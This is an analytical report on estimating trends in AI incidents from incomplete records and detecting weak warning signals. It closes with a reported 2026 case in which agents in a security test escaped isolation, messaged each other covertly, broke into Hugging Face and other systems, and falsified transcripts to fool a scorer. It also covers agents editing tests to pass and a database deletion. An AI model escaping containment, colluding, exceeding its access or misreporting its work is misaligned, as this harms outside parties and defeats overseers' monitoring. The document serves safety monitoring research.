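If reporting delays are fairly stable, analysts can use older incidents to correct for them. Suppose 40% of the incidents that eventually enter a database do so within three months (an invented figure, like the next one). If the database has 8 incidents from the latest quarter, the eventual number is likely to be about 20. This correction accounts for late reports but not for failures that nobody will ever report, and it is very unreliable for the last few weeks, for which almost no reports have arrived. Analysts need both the date of each event and the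 date it was entered to make the correction.

Reporting delays are a particular problem for short trials. Consider a company that reviews 30,000 tasks immediately after a three-month trial and finds no reported failures. If a failure has a 6% chance of ever being reported, and only 40% of those reports have arrived so far, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 in 240, rather than the 1 in 600 it would be if all the reports had arrived. Silent defects may take longer to surface than the trial lasted, so the company should keep checking the trial's output after the trial ends.

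## Separating greater danger from greater use and attention

An analyst who can't tell how many failures are missing from a record can still ask whether failures are becoming more common. Dividing the equation for expected reports in one period by the same equation for an earlier period gives

growth in reports = growth in failure rate × growth in exposure × growth in reporting probability

Each growth term is the later value divided by the earlier one. In the opening section's invented example, reports quadrupled even though the agent's failure rate halved, because 0.5 × 5 × 1.6 = 4.

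A trend is easier to estimate than a total because a constant bias cancels. If the reporting probability is the same in both periods, the last term is 1, and the estimated trend is the same whether people report 5% of failures or 0.5%. If the probability changes, the analyst will mistake that for a change in danger.

The average probability that a failure is reported can also change because the mix of failures changes, even if people's reporting habits stay the same. Suppose people report 30% of deletions and 0.5% of silent defects (invented figures). If deletions go from half of all failures to a tenth, the average reporting probability falls from about 15% to 3.5%. Tracking each failure mode separately avoids this problem.

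### A method for comparing two periods

Mengesha and colleagues built their monitoring framework around this problem. It starts with a precisely worded question in four parts: subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. A question about coding agents might look like this:

| Part | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who or what is at risk | Agent sessions in which nobody approves each action |
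| Opportunity | What makes the harm possible | The agent has permission to delete live data |
| Risk event | The harm to count | The agent deletes live data that the user wanted to keep |
| Timeframe | The period | One quarter |

Keeping the question's wording constant prevents an analyst from counting cancelled commands in one quarter and only completed deletions in the next. But a very narrow question may match almost no recorded incidents, so the analyst may have to broaden it.

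The next step is to estimate harm and exposure separately for each period, using the best available evidence. The framework ranks that evidence in four tiers:

1. An authoritative source measures the quantity directly, as crash filings do.
2. The analyst combines several partial sources.
3. Experts suggest a plausible range.
4. The analyst abstains, because the range is too wide or the experts can't agree.

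Confidence in the result depends on the weaker of the two estimates. Three of the paper's five worked questions end without a classification. One of those three concerns wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition. Only a few cases a year are documented, and nobody publishes a full count of searches by state and local police, who run most of them.

When both trends are clear enough, their directions give one of four trajectories:

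| | Harm per unit of exposure falls | Harm per unit of exposure rises |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure grows** | Mitigating: keep monitoring | Escalating: investigate urgently |
| **Exposure shrinks** | Receding: continue what works | Concentrating: protect those still exposed |

These labels describe a trend's direction, not its size. The number of people harmed each year can still rise under a mitigating trend, as happened when reported robotaxi crashes per mile fell but total crashes rose.

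### Chatbots and self-harm

The paper's main example is how often, in 2024 and in 2025, a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in conversations where American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

Company disclosures can help inflate counts of AI harms. A language model searching the AI Incident Database found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. When it estimated the number of harms in each entry, the total rose from 2 to at least 10,014. Two entries about general patterns accounted for nearly all of that increase, and one of them was based on OpenAI's statement about suicidal thinking among its users.

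Mengesha and colleagues therefore made their own estimates for both years, including the 4 million inadequate responses mentioned earlier. They first estimated that weekly American users of all chatbots grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025, based on ChatGPT's user numbers and its share of web traffic. They then applied OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They took the share of inadequate responses to be about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, based on OpenAI's tests of its models on difficult conversations of this kind.

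| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3-fold |
| Conversations with an inadequate response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |
| Share with an inadequate response | 60% | 33% | 0.56-fold |

The trajectory is mitigating, even though the estimated number of inadequate responses rose by 1.6 million.

If the 0.15% should have been 0.3% in both years, the first two rows would double but the share of bad responses would not change. A more serious concern is that the estimate treats every chatbot like ChatGPT, whose share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years. But even if ChatGPT had only 60% of users throughout 2025 and the other chatbots kept responding badly 60% of the time, the overall share of bad responses would still have fallen, to about 44%.

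The result depends much more heavily on OpenAI's assessment of its own models. Almost all of the improvement comes from models it released or updated from August 2025 onwards. If those models do worse in long real conversations than in the tests, the improvement is smaller than it looks. An annual comparison also doesn't show when changes happened, and it would miss a problem that appeared and disappeared within the year.

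The researchers assumed, as a rough judgment, that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. A simulation that drew random values from those ranges gave 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

With the same inputs, harm per conversation falls by more than about 5% in roughly 82% of draws and rises by that much in roughly 14%. The method then moves part of the total to "unclassifiable" because the draws disagree about the direction, so the 58.6% is not the probability that chatbots improved. The method also treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, although the researchers calculated harm from exposure. An error in the number of users would affect both and largely cancel in the ratio. If OpenAI's response figures are right, the case for an improvement is stronger than 58.6%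 suggests.

### The Observatory's 4.9-fold rise

No company has published comparable figures for agents that disobey or deceive their users. The best-known trend comes from Shaffer Shane and colleagues, who found that monthly incidents reported on X rose 4.9-fold between October 2025 and March 2026. If agents kept failing at the same rate and people kept reporting the same share of failures, a 4.9-fold growth in agent use would explain the entire rise.

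No published figure measures total agent use over those months, but several measure part of it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity more than doubled between late 2025 and June 2026, which doesn't count any growth within projects. The same study, of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that the share spent operating software, such as deploying or running it, rose from 14% to 21% between October and April. If the total number of sessions doubled in that period, the number of these sessions tripled, and they are probably the ones most likely to affect live systems. The study excludes sessions that run without a user present, which it calls a substantial share of activity.

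Other products grew faster. The fivefold growth in Codex users that Johnston and colleagues report was in the first half of 2026, which overlaps with only part of the Observatory's window. OpenClaw, the agent framework behind several of the incidents, came out in November 2025 and can't have been used much in the first month.

| Assumed growth in agent use | Growth in incidents per unit of use |
|---|---|
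| 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 3-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 4.9-fold | None |
| 8-fold | 0.6-fold |

The first three rows seem plausible. Any growth that remains in the right-hand column could come from a change in the agents' behaviour or in people's readiness to post about it. The data are therefore compatible with agents that became twice as likely to misbehave and with agents that didn't change at all.

Dividing the growth in incidents by the growth in use, and then by the 1.7-fold growth in posts that passed the first screening to correct for attention, may remove the same growth twice. Posts grow partly because more people use agents. Suppose use tripled, the failure rate rose about 1.6-fold and users' posting habits stayed the same. Incidents would rise about 4.9-fold. Dividing by 3 gives the correct 1.6, but dividing again by 1.7 gives just under 1, which hides the rise in the failure rate. The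 screened posts also include complaints about genuine failures, so dividing by them can remove some of the increase in danger as well as the increase in attention. A suitable correction would measure how likely a user is to post about a given failure.

Reporting could also have changed more than the growth in posts suggests. The share of screened posts with good enough evidence to count as incidents rose from 0.2% to 0.6%. Agents may have behaved worse, or users may have learned to include fuller screenshots. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that better evidence could account for some of the rise.

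Changes in use can't easily explain the later dip and recovery in the Observatory's count, because agent use is very unlikely to have halved by June and then doubled within a month. The count could change that quickly if a new model failed more or less often, or if people changed what they posted. Publicity may raise the count in later months, since a headline such as The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) could prompt readers to share incidents they wouldn't otherwise have posted.

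### When reports fall as danger rises

Greater autonomy increases exposure and makes incidents less likely to be detected. Each person can run more tasks, partly because they no longer watch each one.

Both changes are visible in Claude Code. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a standing rule that let some commands run without approval, and that this share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. At businesses that adopted automatic checking, users of that mode submitted about 25% more code changes. Exposure also rises with expertise. In Anthropic's study of sessions, a typical novice's prompt set off about 5 actions and an expert's about 12.

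Experienced users do still interrupt their agents, but they can't interrupt a task that nobody is watching. The following invented example shows what this can do to a record:

| Invented figures | Mostly watched | Mostly unwatched |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1 million | 4 million |
| Failures per 10,000 tasks | 10 | 15 |
| Total failures | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Share of tasks watched | 80% | 5% |
| Reports from watched tasks (10% of failures) | 80 | 30 |
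| Reports from unwatched tasks (0.5% of failures) | 1 | 29 |
| Total reports | 81 | 59 |
| Reports per million tasks | 81 | 15 |

Failures rise sixfold while reports fall by more than a quarter. An analyst who assumed that a constant share of failures is reported would classify the trend as mitigating when it is escalating. Adjusting for use makes this error worse, because reports per task fall by 82%.

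This possibility makes the most encouraging broad figures on AI incidents harder to interpret. Trout and colleagues combined four sources on incidents, including the AI Incident Database and lawsuits, and compared them with five measures of use. Between 2023 and 2025, their incident index grew about 3.8-fold and their usage index about 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. They still found a fall in 44 of the 45 versions that left out one or two of the sources.

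That test can rule out a result that depends on one odd source, but not a result caused by a bias that most of the sources share. Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting has grown as AI has become routine, and that this outweighs the extra attention AI now gets. Reporting alone could explain the whole decline only if the probability of an incident being reported had fallen about fivefold. In the invented example, it falls about eightfold.

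One comparison uses incident and usage figures from the same company. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's index of moderation notices, actions and child-safety reports grew 5.1-fold while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the index fell by only about 12% relative to messages. Better detection may have inflated the index's growth, and most of these users were chatting rather than running agents. Still, the difference between 12% and 80% shows how much the result depends on who collects the figures.

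Separating watched from unwatched tasks would correct the invented example. Reports from watched tasks rise from 100 to 150 per million watched tasks, which matches the true 50% increase in the failure rate. The comparison works only if people's reporting habits stay the same and the tasks they still watch resemble those they watched before. If they now watch only the hardest jobs, the rate would rise even if the agent hadn't changed. The public trackers can't support this comparison, but a company could make it with its own logs. It could also repeat its audits or planted tests in each period to check whether detection has changed.

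Automatic checking of an agent's actions can help a company detect problems while reducing what outsiders see. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses Claude Code, the check blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions from mid-May 2026, according to Anthropic. Each block is a possible near miss that software can record, but the user may have no reason to post about it. On 14 August, automatic checking became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. If public reports fell after that date, the check might have been preventing harm, or fewer users might have been seeing what the agent tried to do.

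## Finding a weak signal among many reports

An analyst has to decide which failure mode to count before estimating a trend. But a new failure mode may first appear in a handful of reports among thousands about other things, and the analyst may not know what to look for.

### Warnings that look obvious afterwards

Weak signals are early, ambiguous signs of a coming change. The business strategist Igor Ansoff popularised the term in *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (1975), written after the Arab oil embargo had caught many large companies unprepared. Most of those companies had modern forecasting and planning systems, the lack of which observers had blamed for similar surprises in earlier decades.

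Ansoff compared this to military surprise. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic study of the subject. The Hoover Institution lists some of the warnings that preceded the Japanese attack of 7 December 1941. Four days earlier, Washington learned that Japanese diplomatic posts were to destroy their codes. On 6 December, FBI agents in Honolulu saw members of the consulate burning papers. Hours before the attack, an American destroyer identified a Japanese submarine in the harbour. Wohlstetter concluded that conflicting information had obscured these signs, and that earlier false alarms had made officials less responsive to warnings.

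If 500 incident reports describe an agent confusing a test system with a live one, and one of those agents later wipes a live database, the report about that agent will look like an obvious warning in hindsight, even though it looked like the other 499 at the time. To judge how clear a warning was, an analyst has to count the similar reports that were not followed by a serious failure.

### Comparing shares of reports

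Drug regulators search large collections of reports with a method called disproportionality analysis. It looks for side effects that make up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed a simple version using the UK's Yellow Card reports:

PRR = share of the drug's reports that concern the side effect / the same share for the comparison drugs

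For AI agents, an analyst can replace the drug with a type of agent and the side effect with a failure mode. Here is an invented example:

| | File deletion | Other problems | All reports | Share about deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unattended agents | 18 | 102 | 120 | 15% |
| Supervised agents | 24 | 576 | 600 | 4% |

The ratio is 15% / 4% = 3.75.

Evans and colleagues set three minimum criteria for a signal: at least 3 cases, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what we would expect if both groups had the same share. Deletions account for 42 of the 720 reports, so we would expect 7 among the 120 reports on unattended agents. There are 18, which is 11 too many, and each of the other three counts is also off by 11. Squaring each difference, dividing by the expected count and adding the results gives

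χ² = 11²/7 + 11²/113 + 11²/35 + 11²/565 ≈ 22.

If the groups didn't really differ, chi-squared would reach 4 only about 5% of the time. The example easily meets all three criteria, so someone should investigate why deletions are so common among the reports on unattended agents.

### A high ratio is not a high risk

The ratio compares shares of reports, so it doesn't show that unattended agents delete files more often. If each group had attempted 1 million tasks, there would be 18 deletion reports for the unattended agents and 24 for the supervised ones, despite the ratio of 3.75. Deletions would make up a larger share of the unattended agents' reports because people report few of those agents' minor problems. A person watching an agent notices slow runs and clumsy commands, while someone who sees only the result may not. If the unattended agents had attempted only 100,000 tasks, they would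 have 7.5 times as many deletion reports per task as the supervised agents, and the ratio would still be 3.75.

The ratio changes only when the mix of reported problems changes. This makes it useful with public trackers, which don't measure exposure, because it stays the same if people report every kind of unattended failure a tenth as often. But it also stays the same if unattended agents become ten times worse at everything.

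In *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024) warn against using these ratios to estimate risk or rank drugs by safety. They recommend having clinicians read the underlying reports before drawing any conclusion about cause. For agents, that would mean reading the logs behind the 18 deletions.

A single publicised case can create a signal. Suppose a new agent has 40 reports, one of which concerns a deletion. That is 2.5% of its reports, compared with 4% for supervised agents. The deletion then becomes famous, and five more posts about it enter the database as separate reports. Now 6 of 45 reports concern deletion, the ratio is 3.3 and chi-squared is about 8. The agent now meets all three criteria, although only one deletion occurred.

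Publicity can also hide a signal. If a famous deletion by a supervised agent prompts 60 other users of supervised agents to report deletions of their own, the share of supervised-agent reports that describe deletions rises from 24 of 600, or 4%, to 84 of 660, or about 13%. The ratio for unattended agents then falls from 3.75 to 1.2, although nothing about those agents has changed.

Both effects are familiar in medicine. Cutroneo and colleagues mention that after cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug, was withdrawn, attention spread to reports of muscle damage with other drugs of the same class. They suggest tracking the ratio over time to see whether it jumped after the publicity, and recalculating it without the reports that may be masking a signal. According to *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*, serious masking is uncommon in large drug databases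 and mostly affects rarely reported events. This is only mildly reassuring for AI, because AI incident databases are much smaller and a few famous products can dominate them.

### When there are only a few reports

Ratios based on very few reports can be extreme. Suppose an agent has one report of an unusual failure when we would expect 0.1. That is 10 times the expected count. The 18 deletions in the earlier example are only 2.6 times the expected 7, but they are much stronger evidence.

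Bayesian methods correct for this by initially assuming that nothing unusual is happening and moving away from that assumption as reports accumulate. This is called shrinkage, because it pulls weakly supported ratios towards 1. A simple version adds 0.5 to both the observed and expected counts. The single report's ratio drops from 10 to 1.5 / 0.6 = 2.5, while the ratio for deletions barely changes, from 2.6 to 2.5.

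The two ratios are now equal, but the one for the single report is much less certain. The plausible range is about 0.2 to 8 for the single report and 1.5 to 3.7 for the deletions. Analysts usually flag a combination only if the bottom of its range is above 1, so they would flag the deletions but not the single report.

That rule prevents many false alarms, but it would have filtered out the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, where one event was enough to reveal the danger. Reports of severe incidents therefore need a different rule. A company could have someone read every report of an attempt to delete live data, however few there are, and use the statistics for the rest.

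### Noticing a rise over time

An analyst can use a cumulative sum chart to notice when a known failure mode is becoming more common. The chart, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for factory inspection, adds up small increases that wouldn't stand out in any one week.

Suppose a company normally gets 2 reports of a failure each week and wants to know if that number doubles to 4 (invented figures). It chooses a reference value between the two, in this case 3, and updates a score every week:

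new score = old score + this week's reports − 3, or zero if the result is negative

The company investigates when the score reaches a threshold, such as 4. If the weekly counts are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 4, the score goes 0, 0, 1, 3, 4 and triggers an alarm in the fifth week. No single week was remarkable, because even at the normal rate about one week in seven would have four or more reports.

A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real increase. If reports arrive independently, the averages are:

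| Threshold | Time between false alarms | Time to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 weeks | 2.4 weeks |
| 4 | 85 weeks | 4.2 weeks |
| 6 | About 8 years | 6 weeks |

Raising the threshold from 4 to 6 reduces false alarms, but many more failures can happen during the extra delay. If people report 5% of failures, 4 reports a week represent about 80 failures, so roughly 150 more would happen before the alarm. But a company that keeps 50 such charts with a threshold of 4 will get a false alarm about every 12 days. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models the same choice for an intelligence analyst, who can alert a decision-maker now or wait for more evidence. The right time to alert depends partly on how likely an attack was to begin with and how quickly the crisis is developing.

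The chart can rise because of greater use as well as greater danger, so the company should raise the reference value as use grows. It also needs to merge duplicate reports, or one widely discussed failure could trigger the alarm by itself.

### Why most alarms can be false

When serious failures are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a company scans 100,000 agent sessions, 50 of which contain a serious failure. Suppose also that its detector flags 90% of those 50 sessions and 1% of the rest. The detector would raise 45 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so about 96% of its alarms would be false.

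A second check on the flagged sessions can remove most of the false alarms. If it keeps 90% of the true alarms and only 5% of the false ones, about 40 true and 50 false alarms remain. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. Asking the same model the same question again would probably remove far fewer false alarms.

Testing many combinations creates false alarms too. An analyst who compares 10 agents on 20 failure modes makes 200 comparisons. If there are no real differences, about 9 will reach a chi-squared of 4 by chance, although the other two criteria will remove some. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* uses the Evans criteria and also corrects for the number of comparisons.

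Searching more material doesn't necessarily find many more real signals. *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* reports a test of this at the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, which monitors news for disease outbreaks. Over two weeks, the institute's staff reported 20 signals. A narrow selection of 1,138 articles contained 15 of them, and a broad selection of 35,546 contained 16. The other four came from restricted official sources, so reading more news would not have found them. Likewise, a wider search of public posts about AI agents can't find failures that appear only in companies' logs.

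### Testing the method against confirmed harms

Evans and colleagues tried their criteria on the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports in the UK. The method produced 481 signals for 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70% were already known side effects, 13% were probably due to the patients' illness, and 17%, or about 80, needed further evaluation. The method can pick out real harms, but doctors may report side effects more readily once they are known. The test also doesn't show how many harms the method missed or whether it would have found the known ones early.

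Evidence that new signals turn out to be real is much weaker. In *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024) followed up 56 newly published suspected side effects of 24 drugs and found no later study that confirmed any of them. One later study examined a suspected link between antiviral drugs and miscarriage, and found no link between the drugs and harm to pregnancies. The other suspected side effects apparently had no proper follow-up, so we don't know how many were false alarms.

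Studies disagree on how well the size of these ratios matches the size of the actual risk. Loke and colleagues describe one that compared the ratios for 125 side effects with the risks found in systematic reviews of medical studies, and the correlation was weak. Another found a significant correlation, but it used 15 side effects established well enough that European regulators had already acted on them, and the method looks better when tested on harms already known to be real.

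A fairer test would use only the reports that existed before anyone confirmed the harm. *Semantic Similarity‐Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events* comes closer to this by using side effects added to US drug labels between 2016 and 2019. *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* reports that the European research programme PROTECT found that, for a given threshold, disproportionality statistics can be chosen mainly for convenience. The threshold matters more, because it determines how early signals appear and how many of them staff have to investigate.

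For AI agents, Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the growth in incidents with the growth in posts about scheming. This comparison works much like a proportional reporting ratio, and it too can show only a change in the mix of posts. To find out how well such signals predict harm, researchers would need to list agent failure modes with their confirmation dates, then check what earlier reports showed.

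### Naming the warning signs in advance

An organisation can decide beforehand which events would worry it and watch for those, instead of searching for any unusual pattern. Intelligence agencies call this approach indications and warning. During the Cold War, the United States used it to watch for signs of attack, such as troop deployments and build-ups of military equipment.

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, apply the approach to AI for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. By loss of control, they mean a hypothetical state in which a system has departed so far from its authorised limits that its operator can't prevent, contain or reverse the unwanted results. They distinguish an indicator, which is a behaviour to watch for, from an indication, which is evidence that the behaviour has occurred. They propose seven indicators:

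| Indicator | Meaning | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned | Missing or inconsistent written reasoning |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users or weak oversight | Behaviour that changes with how easily a user can be influenced |
| Deception | Systematically creating false beliefs | Different answers in tests and in real use |
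| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Hidden errors or resistance to being switched off |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Seeking access or resources beyond those allowed | Unusual permission requests or network connections |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a goal that only matched the intended one in training | Poor results in new situations |
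| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing alignment after deployment | Declining truthfulness or unlogged changes to the model |

Goal misgeneralisation is easiest to see in a simple game. Researchers trained an agent on levels where a coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin to the middle, the agent ignored it and kept going right.

The framework also has six warning levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 1, indications appear only in research. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 includes consistent patterns across several deployments. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, and measurable harm. At Level 5, control has fundamentally failed and corrective measures don't work. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't say which level applies today.

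The levels are hard to apply consistently. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues classify the Replit deletion as deception, self-preservation and scheming. With three indicators and measurable harm, the case could qualify for Level 4, but they also call it isolated and quickly contained, which suggests Level 2. The description of Level 4 doesn't make clear whether a case must meet all its conditions or only some. The classification itself is also debatable, since it attributes a motive to the agent based on an entry in the AI Incident Database.

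The levels also take no account of exposure, so growing use alone could raise the level even while the failure rate falls.

### Watching a list and searching without one

Checking a list of seven named indicators produces fewer chance findings than an open-ended search through hundreds of combinations of behaviours. One well-documented event can also justify a response, even if nobody has compared shares, and the organisation can agree on that response beforehand, when nobody is under pressure.

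A list of indicators can't include what nobody has thought of. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that "unknown unknowns" are a critical limitation. Their seven indicators are about loss of control, so they also leave out many ordinary failures. For example, Grigorev's agent announced what it would do, got his approval and used the wrong inventory, which doesn't clearly match any of the indicators. An open-ended search could still find an unusual number of deletions among the reports about one agent.

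An open-ended search still needs categories. If analysts file every unfamiliar failure under "other", they will never calculate a ratio for a new failure mode. Someone has to read those reports, or use software to group similar ones, and create new categories when a pattern appears.

Once a search has found a plausible failure mode, the analyst can define it precisely, add it to the list and watch for it in new reports. The analyst can't confirm the pattern with the same reports that suggested it, because it was chosen for standing out in those reports.

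The response can be modest while the evidence is weak. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* argues that military planners should prepare to act on ambiguous warnings, because clear ones may never come. A company running an unattended agent might require human approval for deletions during the week it takes to read the logs. If most such warnings turn out to be false, the company loses some convenience, which may be worth it to catch the few that are real.

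## Whether earlier records warned of the 2026 agent incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into the computer systems of several outside organisations. By September, their developers were investigating far more episodes than they had made public. Researchers had already been collecting evidence of agents misbehaving for months, so we can ask whether someone who had read it all by June would have expected what happened.

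### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI tests how well its models can attack software, partly to decide which safeguards they need. In July 2026, agents in one of these tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Nobody was approving the agents' actions, and OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses in its public products.

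OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone found an unauthorised way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The counts are approximate because the researchers had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand long transcripts.

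On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the agents had been trying to get the test's solutions. METR later found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer would judge them. They had misunderstood the scorer, so the attack didn't improve their results.

*Scoop*, an Axios report of 26 September (Mills, 2026), lists several later disclosures: OpenAI's agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online, breached an Australian government website and tried to hack other sites, including US government ones. Parekh adds that, according to an independent report, the agents had accessed a United Nations data site more than 16,000 times between April and June, getting around a filter meant to block them.

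### What was public, and when

Deletions by coding agents such as Replit's were public knowledge by July 2025. Broader collections of evidence appeared in spring 2026. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) recorded the nearly 700 cases in the CLTR study as a single event, two weeks before the date on the CLTR paper. METR's risk report followed in May.

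| Date | What became public | What was not yet public |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Replit's agent deletes a live database | |
| 27 March 2026 | OECD records the CLTR study | |
| 10 April | CLTR's paper | |
| 12 May | | An OpenAI agent leaves a first message for other agents |
| 19 May | METR's risk report | |
| Late May | | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
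| 5 July | | OpenAI's security staff respond to an outage caused by agents |
| 11 July | | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | |
| 20 July | OpenAI describes similar but smaller failures in internal use | |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | |

METR's report came closest to a forecast. METR judged that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could make such a deployment hard to shut down, but expected that to become much more plausible "in the coming months".

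### A familiar failure on an unfamiliar scale

The public evidence gave good warning of the kind of failure that occurred. Shaffer Shane and colleagues had collected cases of agents getting around safeguards to finish a job. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the May findings by saying that agents given hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or appear to, a description that also fits the July incidents well. The report's examples of overreach include breaking out of isolated test environments. The underlying problem is much older. OpenAI compares the agents' cheating to that of a well-known game-playing program that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing a boat race. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American that the behaviour seen in that summer's incidents had roots in an older machine-learning problem.

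Earlier incidents gave less warning of the attack's severity. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the METR investigators, called the attack far more severe than any publicly documented case of its kind. Six months earlier, a typical case was a single agent editing a test so that its own work would pass. Even after OpenAI had announced the intrusion, Cotra assumed that a few agents had escaped separately or that one had started several others. This is better evidence of surprise than a recollection of what people believed in June, because Cotra already knew about the intrusion and still underestimated its scale.

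Agents had also become better at hiding their actions. No agent in METR's earlier catalogue had effectively erased evidence from its logs, but about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated in the July data misreported something the agent had done. These alterations were small and meant to fool the scorer rather than a human investigator, but they could also have misled a person reading the transcripts.

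Much of the severity of the 2026 incidents came from cooperation between agents. They shared discoveries, divided up the work and reached goals that none could have reached alone. Reports about one agent working for one user can't show this. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a campaign newsletter from May, notes that METR's report brought up the risk of "collusion". So the possibility was publicly known, but nobody had the data to estimate its effects.

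The warning scale from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) didn't show the jump either. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed the summer's incidents at Level 2, and the Replit deletion of a year earlier arguably belonged at the same level. IST published its assessment before METR reported how many agents took part, but a scale that can give both events the same level is of little use for tracking severity.

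### The setting and the timing

METR had looked for problems inside AI companies, which is where the intrusion began. CLTR's posts came mostly from people using agents for their own work, and gave no particular reason to worry about security tests. IST had run exercises in April and June 2025 about a loss of control at a leading AI developer. The exercises show that people had imagined the setting, but they aren't evidence of how likely the event was.

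A much closer match came from earlier testing, and it was more useful to anyone running cybersecurity evaluations than hundreds of posts about deleted files. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* describes a model that was accidentally given an impossible cybersecurity task and tried to access the evaluation's infrastructure, which set off a security alert. Impossible tasks were also central in July. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

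METR had already concluded that routine monitoring could catch such behaviour. OpenAI monitored many of its training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests, where monitoring was needed. It later estimated that the August version of its monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That version may have benefited from hindsight, but the estimate supports METR's conclusion.

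METR's warning was less impressive than its timing suggests. The agents broke into Hugging Face less than eight weeks after METR warned about the coming months, but the warning was about rogue deployments becoming harder to shut down and, as summarized here, gave no probability or end date. METR had assessed the companies between mid-February and mid-March. By the time the report came out, part of what readers took as a warning about the future had already happened. OpenAI's agents had begun leaving messages for one another, and agents at Anthropic had broken into at least one outside system.

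### What the companies' own records contained

OpenAI had a much more specific warning than anything in public, in messages that one team had seen in May. When agents caused the outage in early July, security staff closed some of the routes the agents had used and restarted the tests. The people leading that response didn't know the significance of the messages. A warning at Babcock & Wilcox before Three Mile Island had similarly failed to reach the people who needed it. Three days after OpenAI restarted the tests, the agents were inside Hugging Face.

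OpenAI's logs also contained possible early warning signs. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model, it found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had both become more common as training went on. Nobody appears to have acted on these trends before the attack. An analyst who had seen them in June would have had a reason, unavailable from any public tracker, to expect trouble from this particular model.

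Supervised use had already exposed a similar failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a long-running model that got around restrictions during limited, monitored internal use. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that looks at the whole session. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and it judged those they missed to be minor.

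This is how a supervised stage is supposed to work. OpenAI restored access several weeks before it published its account of the failure on 20 July, so it apparently understood the failure before the Hugging Face attack. Yet the security tests ran without comparable monitoring. Outsiders couldn't have pointed out this difference in monitoring beforehand because the account appeared only after the intrusion.

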